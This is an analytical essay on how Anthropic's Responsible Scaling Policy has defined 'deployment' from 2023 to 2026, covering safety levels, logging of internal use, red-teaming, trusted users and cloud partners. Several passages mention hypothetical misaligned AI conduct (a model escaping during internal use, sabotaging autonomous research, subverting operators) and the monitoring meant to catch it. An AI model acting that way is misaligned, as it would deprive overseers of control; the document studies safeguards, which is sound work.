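# How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has defined deployment, 2023 to 2026

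## The policy, its safety levels and why the meaning of deployment matters

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, manages catastrophic risks from those models under a voluntary, published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It issued the first version in September 2023 and has amended or rewritten it eight times since. The policy's basic principle is that safety measures should increase with a model's capabilities. Which measures apply has also depended on whether Anthropic is training, storing or deploying the model. The definition of deployment matters because a company can run a model for paying customers, for its own programmers, for a handful of trusted biologists or with no human reader at all, and its promises about misuse depend on which of these it counts as deployment.

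In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), gives no figures and covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with lesser harms, such as bias and misinformation, elsewhere.

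### Who changes the policy and who interprets it

Anthropic's board of directors approved the policy before the company announced it (Anthropic, 2023). The board also had to approve any later change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The arrangement is still roughly the same under version 3.4, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

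Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means when it is unclear, including whether a particular use counts as deployment. No regulator enforces the policy. Employees can report breaches, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

The wording has already caused one public dispute. In 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, accused the company of breaking its own policy by publishing its discussion of a new model's risks too late. Anthropic had given "launch partners" access to the model, Mythos, weeks before announcing it. Anthropic had not defined public release, and the critic could see no principled definition that included a later release to about 40 more organisations but excluded the launch partners. This is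 one outsider's reading, and Anthropic could reply that the announcement made the release public, not the number of users, but it would then be defining the term after the event.

### How the conditional commitments work

Under a typical RSP commitment, if a model reaches a given threshold, Anthropic must have certain safeguards in place before taking a particular action.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability. The two that matter most for the meaning of deployment were called CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 in 2025. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

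The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the 2023 scheme, ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous knowledge that was too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, in this tier. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic admitted that the biosafety analogy is weak in one respect, because the worst pathogens already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had yet built. In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could mean either the safeguards or a model that needed them, but since version 2.0 it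 has meant only the safeguards.

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and whenever its "effective compute" grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the same result would have taken without better training methods.) Anthropic intended the tests to detect warning signs before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin between the two points. If a model showed those signs, Anthropic could continue training only if the next level's security was already in place. Otherwise it had to pause and work out how dangerous the model was. Deployment had separate requirements, so a model that was fully trained and securely stored might still need further safeguards before Anthropic could deploy it.

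In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It kept separate conditions on training and deployment. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

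Version 3.0 weakened this structure considerably. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declined to follow the industry recommendations on its own. The remaining commitments are uneven. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. For automated research, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published roadmap.

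### Using a model and merely holding one

Anthropic sorts its safeguards by two different dangers. Somebody may use a model to do harm, or somebody may steal it.

Anthropic puts barriers between the user and the model to guard against harmful use. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers, which are separate AI models that score both the user's messages and the main model's answers for danger. In plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, one classifier would update its score as the answer appeared, so that it could react before the answer was complete, and slower ones would review the conversation afterwards. A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets past such barriers. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find jailbreaks before somebody malicious does. Anthropic hires experts for this, pays outsiders through "bug bounties", and has begun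 to automate the work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 it met its goal of developing an internal method that is at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined.

These safeguards do not stop a thief who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model on other computers without a classifier watching. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals, which Anthropic assumed in 2023 could "almost certainly" be done for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. A dangerous model is therefore a risk even if nobody at Anthropic ever runs it. Security measures address this risk by limiting who can access the weights, strictly controlling software and watching closely for intruders. They do not prevent a customer with an ordinary account from jailbreaking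 the model.

Version 1.0 called the safeguards against theft "containment measures" and those on use "deployment measures". In versions 2.0 to 2.2 they became the Security Standard and the Deployment Standard. In 2023 Anthropic counted misuse as a deployment risk even when its own malicious or compromised staff were responsible. But it classed a model escaping on its own during internal use as a risk of possession, although a model can hardly escape unless somebody is running it. Such cases are hard to classify, and they become more important as models do more work without supervision.

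### The versions

Anthropic lists the policy's versions and their dates on its website. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, so there had been no new version since July.

- Version 1.0 (19 September 2023): the first policy, with safety levels and separate measures for containment and deployment.
- Version 2.0 (15 October 2024): capability thresholds, and deployment safeguards that vary with the setting.
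- Version 2.1 (31 March 2025): a new weapons threshold concerning state programmes, and two AI research thresholds in place of one.
- Version 2.2 (14 May 2025): a narrower range of insiders against whom the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect.
- Version 3.0 (24 February 2026): a complete rewrite, with public Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap.
- Version 3.1 (2 April 2026): a clearer threshold for automated research, and a reminder that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it.
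- Version 3.2 (29 April 2026): power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May 2026): a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and new rules on updates between Risk Reports.
- Version 3.4 (8 July 2026): another revision of the automated research threshold, and unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff.

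### Seven uses of a model

Selling access to a chatbot is clearly deployment. Six other uses are less obvious, and the policy's versions do not treat them all alike.

1. Public products and the API. Anyone can open an account with the Claude app, or connect their own software to the model through the API, the interface for programmers. Anthropic knows little about most of these people, so its standard safeguards apply.
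2. Everyday use by employees. An Anthropic engineer asks the model to fix some code, or a lawyer has it summarise a contract. The company knows who these users are, but internal tools can be less restricted than the public product, and an employee may be malicious or have been compromised.
3. Outputs generated in training and research. In reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers, and an automatic process rewards the good ones. Often no person reads them. The model is certainly running, though it is hard to say who the user is.
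4. Safety testing with safeguards reduced. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know the answers. To measure what it knows, testers need a version that does not refuse, which is also the version an attacker would want.
5. Access for vetted outsiders. A cancer researcher may need biological help that the classifiers would block. Anthropic's 2024 plans provided for such cases, with a check on how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the work.
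6. Service through a cloud partner. Many businesses reach Claude through another company's cloud platform. The customer's records may then be in an account that Anthropic does not run, and the safeguards depend partly on a contract.
7. Autonomous AI research inside the company. Here the model plans experiments, writes the code and runs it, with little human direction. The main worry is no longer a person misusing the model. The model itself might sabotage the work, or research might speed up beyond what anyone can oversee.

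Autonomous research was a distant prospect in 2023 and is now the most pressing of the seven. METR, an evaluation group, had access to confidential Anthropic data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

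On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). General release makes a model available through the app and the API. A company can still use a model it has not released to the public to write code and run experiments internally.

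### Four ways a use can escape deployment safeguards

The simplest way to avoid the safeguards on deployment is to define the word narrowly. If "deployment" means release to customers, an employee's session with the model is not deployment, and the safeguards do not apply to it. Anthropic could leave them off without breaking its policy, and an outside reviewer would have no requirement to check the company against. The dispute over Mythos was also about a definition, in that case of the word "public".

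A use that clearly counts as deployment can also escape additional safeguards on use if the threshold the model has crossed requires only security. Anthropic must then protect the weights from theft, but it need not add safeguards on use, whether the user is an outside customer or an automated researcher in its own data centre. The AI R&D-4 threshold came close to this in 2025. Besides security, it required an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has mitigated them, but it did not require the Deployment Standard. Changing the definition of deployment would not add safeguards when the threshold does not require them.

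In other cases, Anthropic counts the use as deployment but requires less. Since version 2.0, for example, it has accepted access controls and monitoring for employees, safety testers and sufficiently trusted users, whereas a product open to everyone had to withstand intensive red-teaming. Whether this leaves a gap depends on how good the monitoring is. Good monitoring of a few hundred known people may well protect better than a classifier applied to millions of strangers, but it may also miss an insider who knows what it is designed to detect.

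Finally, Anthropic can write an express exception. A footnote to version 1.0 let it consider switching off its ASL-2 detection tools in a few extremely low-risk cases that actively involved its own staff. Readers can see from an exception what the rule would otherwise have required and on what conditions Anthropic set it aside, which they can't see from a narrow definition.

A use that falls outside the deployment safeguards in one of these ways may still be protected, because the security rules cover the weights and Anthropic can do more than its policy requires. The safeguards also depend on which thresholds a model has reached, so a use can be exempt under one threshold and covered under another. For a model that has reached both CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, Anthropic may have to provide a full set of barriers against weapons misuse in users' conversations, while the model's research ability adds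 requirements for security and an affirmative case but no further barriers of that kind.

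## Version 1.0 (September 2023): rules for producing outputs inside or outside the company

Version 1.0 does not define "deployment", so readers have to infer its meaning from the two kinds of risk it distinguishes, the headings of a table and the safeguards it lists for ASL-3 models. Most of this evidence suggests a broad meaning that covers use of a model by employees as well as customers. Other passages plainly use the word to mean release to customers, and the broad meaning, taken literally, would have stopped Anthropic from testing a dangerous model or finishing its training.

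### Active use and possession

Anthropic divided catastrophic risks into deployment risks, which arise from "active use" of a model, and containment risks, which arise from "merely possessing" one. Deployment risks covered misuse by internal users as well as harm caused by people using the API or another public interface.

In the policy's summary table, the containment column is headed "Required to store model weights" and the deployment column "Required for internal/external use". Anthropic was more explicit for ASL-3, promising more measures for producing a model's outputs "(externally or internally)" than for merely training or possessing the model.

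Under this wording, the test is whether the model produces an output, regardless of who reads it or whether they work for Anthropic.

By that test, a model escaping during internal use should have been a deployment risk, but Anthropic classified it as a containment risk. Perhaps this was because escape, like theft, leaves a copy of the model outside the company's control. The choice also had a practical advantage, because containment measures governed training. Anthropic would have needed protection against escape before it trained a model capable of escaping, not just before it released one.

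At ASL-3, though, the classification made little difference. Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the real world or get past even simple security, so the containment measures at that level mainly addressed theft of the model. The deployment list included monitoring for unexpected actions by the model, which might have caught an attempted escape. Some limits on use were in the security appendix, where Anthropic promised to block malicious queries and cap how many times each set of credentials could run the model.

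### What an ASL-3 model would have needed

Anthropic listed seven deployment measures for ASL-3, on top of everything it required at ASL-2.

The most demanding was a red-team test that the model had to pass. World-class experts, working with prompt engineers, would attack the deployment, and the model would pass only if they could not extract information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. They would cover at least cybersecurity and the extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, and it did not want testers who were students or had only general expertise. It might also run controlled experiments comparing the success of two groups with roughly the skills of real attackers, one with access to the model and one without.

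The experts would attack the model with its refusal training and misuse detection in place. Whether a model belonged at ASL-3 depended instead on the knowledge it contained, including anything it would refuse to share. A model could therefore contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon and still pass the red-team test, if no one could extract it. When Anthropic launched the policy, it stressed that it was committing to a particular red-teaming result, not just to running the test.

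This testing would have to cover every mode of access Anthropic offered, including fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data. Anthropic warned that passing might be difficult or impossible if it released a model's weights or offered unmoderated fine-tuning, so the requirement came close to banning both for ASL-3 models.

As a second line of defence, classifiers or other automated tools would look for attempts at catastrophic misuse by particular users or customers. In the most serious cases, Anthropic would work with law enforcement or national security authorities. The model's inputs and outputs also had to be kept for at least 30 days to help in an emergency. A business that used Claude through a cloud platform could keep them itself, in its own cloud account. Anthropic said it would explore exceptions for low-risk uses where it could guarantee safety.

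The internal usage controls are the most important of the seven measures for the meaning of deployment. Anthropic promised to apply the same automated detection to its own internal use and that of its distribution partners. It also promised to log every output with its input, keep both for at least 30 days, and monitor the logs for abnormal activity. Its examples of internal use were red-teaming, reinforcement learning and other research and development. The logging rule covered "all internal use", even when the outputs served as training data.

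Anthropic would monitor the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". It promised to take alarms seriously and respond promptly. No staff could read everything that a large reinforcement learning run produces, so software would have had to do most of the monitoring. Thirty days is also a fairly short time to keep logs. If an insider worked slowly, or a model's odd behaviour only made sense months later, the relevant logs might already have been deleted, unless Anthropic chose to keep them longer.

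Under tiered access, a small group of vetted users could use model abilities that Anthropic withheld from everyone else. The users' purpose had to be legitimate, beneficial, and impossible to separate from the dangerous ability. Anthropic had to be able to grant access safely and with enough oversight.

Under the last two measures, Anthropic would exchange information with other AI companies on red-teaming results, national security threats and models' ability to replicate themselves, within legal and security limits. It would also promptly fix any jailbreak or detection failure it learned of that enabled catastrophic harm. Its example of "promptly" was half the time in which the harm could realistically occur, so if attackers needed ten days to exploit a jailbreak, Anthropic would have five to stop them. It would also maintain a public channel through which people could report such weaknesses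 privately.

### Duties on distribution partners

Anthropic said that, at every safety level, it must ensure that companies distributing Claude, such as cloud platforms, followed its safety protocols when using or licensing its models. It would check that each partnership contract was compatible with the ASL system, and the contract had to require the partner to use the models under "the same or similar safety measures".

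A distribution partner's own staff may use Claude, as well as its customers. The internal usage controls named distribution partners, so the logging rule would have covered a cloud company's engineer experimenting with an ASL-3 model. Anthropic did not explain how it would check that a partner was keeping such logs, so for this use the safeguard depended on the contract and the partner's willingness to honour it.

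### Where the broad meaning breaks down

If every output from an ASL-3 model had required every deployment measure, Anthropic could not have red-teamed the model, because red-teaming requires outputs and passing it was one of the measures. Anthropic also could not have tested for signs of ASL-4 abilities, because those tests need outputs too.

Training is a harder case because Anthropic had contrasted producing outputs with "merely training", and reinforcement learning does both at once. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text and doesn't need to write answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself.

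Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to a model that was dangerous at any stage of training, for example after pretraining but before reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers, and companies use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Read literally, the policy would have barred Anthropic from using this method to teach a dangerous model to refuse until the model had passed a test that assumed it already refused.

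Anthropic's procedure for dangerous models listed containment measures, but not deployment measures, among the conditions for continuing to train a model with ASL-3 warning signs, although the remaining training might well include reinforcement learning.

Elsewhere in version 1.0, deployment plainly means release to customers. If a deployed model proved more dangerous than the tests had shown, Anthropic would "halt further deployment to new customers" and check existing deployments for emergencies. Anthropic allowed for a possible delay between training and deployment, and planned to publish test results after deployment where it could. In its launch announcement, it compared the policy with the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on the market. These passages would make little sense if running a model for the first time counted as deploying it.

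Eight months later, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic admitted that the original policy was ambiguous in some cases, but didn't list them. It described the ASL-3 safeguards it was then building as protection against theft of the weights and against misuse "via our product surfaces", such as Claude.ai and two cloud services, Google's Vertex and Amazon's Bedrock. It said it would red-team the whole system before deployment. These statements suggest that the people carrying out the policy mostly took deployment to mean products.

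### A strict and a practical reading

On a strict reading, Anthropic deploys a model whenever it uses the model to produce an output, and each such use needs the full set of measures. On a practical reading, only releasing a model to users outside the company is deployment, and all other uses fall under the internal usage controls, a smaller set of rules. The requirements for the seven uses of an ASL-3 model differ between the two readings.

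| Use | Strict reading | Practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Public products and the API | All the measures | All the measures |
| Everyday use by employees | All the measures, including a red-team test of internal tools | Detection, 30-day logs and monitoring |
| Outputs generated in training and research | All the measures, before reinforcement learning can start | Detection, 30-day logs and monitoring |
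| Safety testing with safeguards reduced | Impossible in effect, since a model without refusals could hardly pass the red-team test | Detection, 30-day logs and monitoring |
| Access for vetted outsiders | The tiered access conditions and a full red-team test | The tiered access conditions, with a red-team test that allows for the vetting |
| Service through a cloud partner | All the measures, for customers and the partner's staff alike | All the measures for customers; detection, logs and monitoring for the partner's staff |
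| Autonomous AI research inside the company | All the measures | Detection, 30-day logs and monitoring, including for unexpected actions by the model |

The practical reading is better for training and testing, because nobody could follow the strict one. It also fits the list. Anthropic promised "an additional set of measures" for outputs, which need not mean that every measure applies to every output. Anthropic is also unlikely to have written separate rules for internal use if the full set already applied there.

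Version 1.0 is less clear about everyday use by employees. Anthropic could have red-teamed an internal chatbot before giving it to staff, so the argument from impossibility doesn't apply here. The table's heading and the mention of malicious insiders suggest that Anthropic should have red-teamed it first, but the many references to customers suggest that it didn't have to.

For autonomous research, the choice of reading matters less than the table suggests, because a red-team test shows whether a person can get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, not whether a model working with little supervision would sabotage the research. Anthropic left that question mostly to ASL-4, which it only sketched tentatively. The sketch includes an affirmative case that the model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures. It also includes automated detection, across all "internal and external"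 use, of attempts to cause harm, steal weights or alter training runs, with alarms that would trigger a shutdown.

Even there, Anthropic explained the danger of a model capable of autonomous AI research by saying that its weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". This explanation concerns what somebody else could do with a stolen copy, which is a containment risk, rather than what the model might do in Anthropic's own research.

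### How outsiders read the internal rules

Some outsiders gave Anthropic credit for covering internal use at all. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, wrote that Anthropic's policy "treats internal deployment like external deployment" and that OpenAI's had almost no protections for internal deployment. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures did cover both kinds of deployment, but the quotation overstates how similarly the policy treated them, unless one takes the strict reading.

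Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied in the same discussion that his company used "deployment" to mean external deployment unless it stated otherwise, because most AI researchers use the word that way. If Anthropic's staff did too, that would explain why so much of version 1.0 assumes that a deployed model has customers. It would also suggest that Anthropic chose the phrase "internal/external use" deliberately, since it departs from that usage.

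Stein-Perlman was less worried about employees misusing an AI than about the AI scheming and escaping while a company used it to develop other AIs. Shah agreed that DeepMind's deployment safeguards were only for misuse. Another participant called Anthropic's approach to internal deployment a good sign, but said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it would protect internal use of models at around ASL-4.

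*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024) compares Anthropic's policy with those of OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separated the risks of possessing a model from those of actively using it. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated the risk after safeguards "medium" or below, but it could keep developing one rated "high". DeepMind suggested "automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments" as one illustrative safeguard. Anthropic made a firmer promise than DeepMind, because it set a minimum period for keeping logs and did not exempt small-scale use.

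Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) checked version 1.0 against British government guidance in *Responsible Scaling*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They reproduced the table's heading about internal and external use, but their own example of a deployment risk was harm by users of an API. They counted the internal usage controls among the policy's strengths, but thought monitoring after deployment was limited to automated detection. They recommended human involvement and security centres that operate around the clock.

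Anderson-Samways and colleagues quoted wording on this point from the ASL-4 sketch. Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments went somewhat further, with monitoring of internal logs and a prompt response to alarms. Their criticism is still partly fair, because Anthropic did not state who would watch the logs or how closely. They also wanted external audits to begin at ASL-3, but Anthropic had mentioned them only for ASL-4. This difference matters considerably for internal use, because outsiders can try to jailbreak a public chatbot but can't tell without an audit whether a company keeps logs of its own research.

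### The rules that applied in practice

Anthropic never had to follow the ASL-3 measures of version 1.0, because it classified no model as ASL-3 before it replaced that version in October 2024. In May 2024 it still called its current practices the ASL-2 Standard, and all its models were still under that standard when it issued version 2.1 in March 2025. Claude Opus 4 became the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

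Anthropic based these classifications on its own tests. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the October 2024 rewrite, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation", meaning that testers had gotten the model to do noticeably less than it could. But the employee thought it unlikely that better testing would have put the model over a threshold, because it was so far below. Participants also argued about whether the autonomy threshold referred to five listed tasks or to a wider class of similar tasks. Anthropic had changed the tasks in its tests without first amending the policy, and it later acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous about whether this was allowed.

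In practice, Anthropic had to follow the ASL-2 list. The table's heading about internal and external use also applied to this list, but most of the items were about products. Anthropic promised to publish model cards describing each model's abilities and limitations, enforce an acceptable use policy, and give users of Claude.ai and the API a way to report dangerous outputs. It would also train models to refuse harmful requests, which would affect employees too if they used the same version. Classifiers checked prompts and answers on Claude.ai, on the API and at distribution partners. Anthropic did not mention classifiers on its internal tools, and the ASL-2 list had no 30-day rule.

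A footnote let Anthropic consider switching off these classifiers for extremely low-risk work involving its staff, in cases that "may be negotiated" one by one. The word "negotiated" suggests a customer or partner working with Anthropic's staff. If the footnote covered only such joint work, it is little evidence about purely internal use. If it also covered employees working alone, the classifiers must normally have applied to their work, or there would have been nothing to switch off. An automatic process with no staff involved could not have qualified under either interpretation.

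Anthropic limited the footnote to ASL-2. It wrote no matching exception for its own staff at ASL-3, and would have had to log even a red team's conversations with the model.

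## Version 2.0 (October 2024): lighter requirements for employees and trusted users

Anthropic dropped the 30-day logging rule in version 2.0 of the policy, on 15 October 2024, before any model had triggered it. The definition of deployment safeguards now covered use by Anthropic's own employees, but the requirements were lighter for employees, safety testers and trusted outsiders than for general users.

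### Two standards that a threshold can require separately

Under version 1.0, a model that reached ASL-3 needed all the ASL-3 measures, regardless of which danger had placed it at that level. In version 2.0, Anthropic divided these measures into a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. It also listed "Required Safeguards" for each capability threshold, which could include one standard without the other.

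The weapons threshold, which Anthropic later named CBRN-3, required both ASL-3 standards. The threshold for automated AI research required security safeguards but not the Deployment Standard. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, but it promised to keep studying the danger, to test models before or after deployment, and to consider tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced hacking abilities. The 2023 policy had required the red-team test for every ASL-3 model to cover cybersecurity. Under version 2.0, then, the meaning of "deployment" affected the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse only for models past the weapons threshold.

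Anthropic defined Deployment Standards as measures for the safe use of models by "external users (i.e., our users and customers)" and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)". That made it hard to argue that employees' use fell outside the standard altogether. But the policy did not define deployment itself, and none of the twelve entries in its glossary is for "deployment". In its definition of Security Standards, Anthropic described a model's life as running "from development to deployment", which suggests that deployment is a late stage that a model still in training has not reached.

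The new definition also changed the test from whether a model produced an output to whether somebody used the model. The two tests give the same result when a customer or an engineer uses the model directly. But Anthropic did not say whether the researcher who starts a reinforcement learning run counts as the user or whether the run has no user.

Anthropic promised to try, in the next policy update, to clear up any unintentional ambiguity. It did not mention any clarification of "deployment" when it described the next two updates, versions 2.1 and 2.2.

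### The seven criteria

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts to misuse the ability that had crossed the threshold. The policy set seven criteria for showing this.

1. Threat modelling. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which an adversary could catastrophically misuse the deployed system, and must revise the map as necessary.
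2. Defence in depth. It must build several layers of protection, each designed to catch attempts that got past the others. Training the model to refuse a high proportion of harmful requests could be one of them.
3. Red-teaming. It must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to extract dangerous information consistently from "any generally accessible systems". Information counts as dangerous here if it greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
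4. Rapid remediation. It must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other failures before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm.
5. Monitoring. It must state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review the system regularly against it.
6. Trusted users. It must set criteria for sharing a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance.
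7. Third-party environments. It must document how its models will meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems, where the safeguards may differ.

All seven criteria are about people misusing a model. Anthropic wrote of adversaries, threat actors, misuse attempts and jailbreaks, and none of the criteria covers the possibility that the model itself might act against the company. Elsewhere in the policy, however, Anthropic gave an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk for which it expected to refine the framework.

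Only the red-teaming criterion is limited to generally accessible systems. Anthropic did not define the phrase, but it gave Claude.ai and the API as examples of general access in the non-binding safeguard plans that accompanied version 2.0. An internal chatbot would not be generally accessible in that sense, even if every employee could open it. It could still be a "deployed system", the term Anthropic used in several other criteria.

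In a footnote, Anthropic declined to specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark for red-teaming. It explained that a sensible pass mark would depend partly on how good its monitoring was and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. It repeated its 2023 warning that a model might be unable to pass if Anthropic offered unmoderated fine-tuning, but added "to untrusted users", which suggests that trusted users might get such access.

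### Changes from the 2023 list

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Producing outputs "externally or internally" | Use by customers and employees |
| Red-team test | World-class experts; at least many dozens of hours per topic; cybersecurity as well as weapons | No set hours or pass mark; only the ability that crossed the threshold; only generally accessible systems |
| Forms of access | A test of every form on offer, including fine-tuning | A footnote about released weights and unmoderated fine-tuning |
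| Automated detection | Classifiers or similar tools for customers, Anthropic's staff and partners' staff | No specific tool, and no separate rule for internal use |
| Logs | At least 30 days, including all internal use | "Any necessary retention" |
| The model's own actions | Monitoring of internal logs for unexpected real-world actions | No counterpart |
| Access to dangerous abilities | Vetted users whose beneficial purpose requires the dangerous ability | Trusted users, under criteria that Anthropic would set |
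| Cloud partners | A contract requiring the same or similar safety measures | Documentation of how models would meet the criteria there |
| Fixing jailbreaks | For example, within half the time in which catastrophic harm could occur | Before an attacker's ability to do harm meaningfully increases |
| Other AI companies | Exchange of information on threats and red-teaming results | No counterpart |

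Anthropic described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", which would let it change its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. They were stricter in some respects, though. In 2023, Anthropic promised to fix a dangerous jailbreak when somebody reported one, whereas in 2024 it had to show in advance that it would find such jailbreaks. It also had to present its evidence in a Safeguards Report and reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

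For internal use, though, the switch to outcomes weakened the requirements considerably. It is easy to check whether a company keeps its logs for 30 days. Version 2.0 mentioned keeping logs only among its examples of how Anthropic might meet the remediation, monitoring and trusted-user criteria. Anthropic could hardly monitor use without keeping some record for some time, but it would decide how long was necessary, with no minimum to meet. It also no longer promised to log the outputs that it used for training.

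Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-2 list, which still applied to all its models. In 2023, the list's exception for extremely low-risk work involving Anthropic's own personnel applied to the classifiers that check prompts and answers. In version 2.0, Anthropic moved the exception to the filters and checks on its fine-tuning products. The 2023 text said Anthropic "would consider" switching the tools off in such cases, while the new text described cases in which they are off. For ordinary use, the list now referred to automated detection in general and no longer named the products it covered, so it was no clearer than before about internal tools.

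### Whether employees are trusted users

Anthropic described its requirements for internal use most plainly in the changelog at the end of the document. Systems open to general access would still have to pass intensive red-teaming, but for "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would "instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring".

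Even this sentence leaves unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. Anthropic introduced it by saying that safeguards could differ with the "deployment context", which implies that internal use is a kind of deployment. But in the sentence itself, Anthropic used the word "deployments" only for trusted users, as if internal use and safety testing were something else.

The trusted-user criterion in the body of the policy applies when Anthropic shares a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and it doesn't mention employees or safety testing. The controls that replace those safeguards must provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic's examples are vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and an incident procedure. The changelog doesn't include the requirement for equivalent assurance.

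The difference would matter for an engineer at Anthropic who uses an internal research tool with the classifiers switched off. If employees are trusted users, Anthropic must decide which of them may use the tool and demonstrate that its other controls protect as well as the missing classifiers would. If the changelog states a separate rule, a restricted login and some monitoring are enough, even if the monitoring is weak. On a third interpretation, the internal tool is a deployed system like any other, and Anthropic would have to satisfy every criterion except red-teaming. The definition of Deployment Standards supports this interpretation because it explicitly mentions employees.

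Anthropic probably meant employees to count as trusted users, since the changelog entry has a heading about "deployments with trusted users" and reads like a summary of that criterion. If so, the rule for employees is fairly demanding as written. But it is hard to apply, because Anthropic offered no way to compare, say, background checks on a team of biologists with the proportion of dangerous questions that a classifier catches. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to judge whether the two were equivalent.

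Anthropic listed its own employees among the potential thieves from whom the ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect the model weights. But an employee who wanted help with a weapon would not need to steal the weights, only to ask a model that was running without classifiers.

### Other rules that depend on the word

Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 sufficed, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 Required Safeguards in place and confirmed that the model did not need ASL-4. This condition also applies to internal use, at least in part, because running a model requires storing it. Taken literally, the condition is too strict. The Required Safeguards at the weapons threshold include the Deployment Standard, so Anthropic could not even have stored a dangerous model until it had finished red-teaming its public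 products. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic treated storage as a matter for security alone, and it presumably meant the same here. In that case, only the Security Standard would protect a model that employees used but that Anthropic did not consider deployed.

Under version 2.0, if a model required the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable. A footnote said that meeting this standard was "alone sufficient to continue training", even if Anthropic had not met the Deployment Standard. This resolved the conflict in version 1.0 between the rules on outputs and the needs of reinforcement learning. It also removed a safeguard, because version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to scan and log the answers that an ASL-3 model wrote during training.

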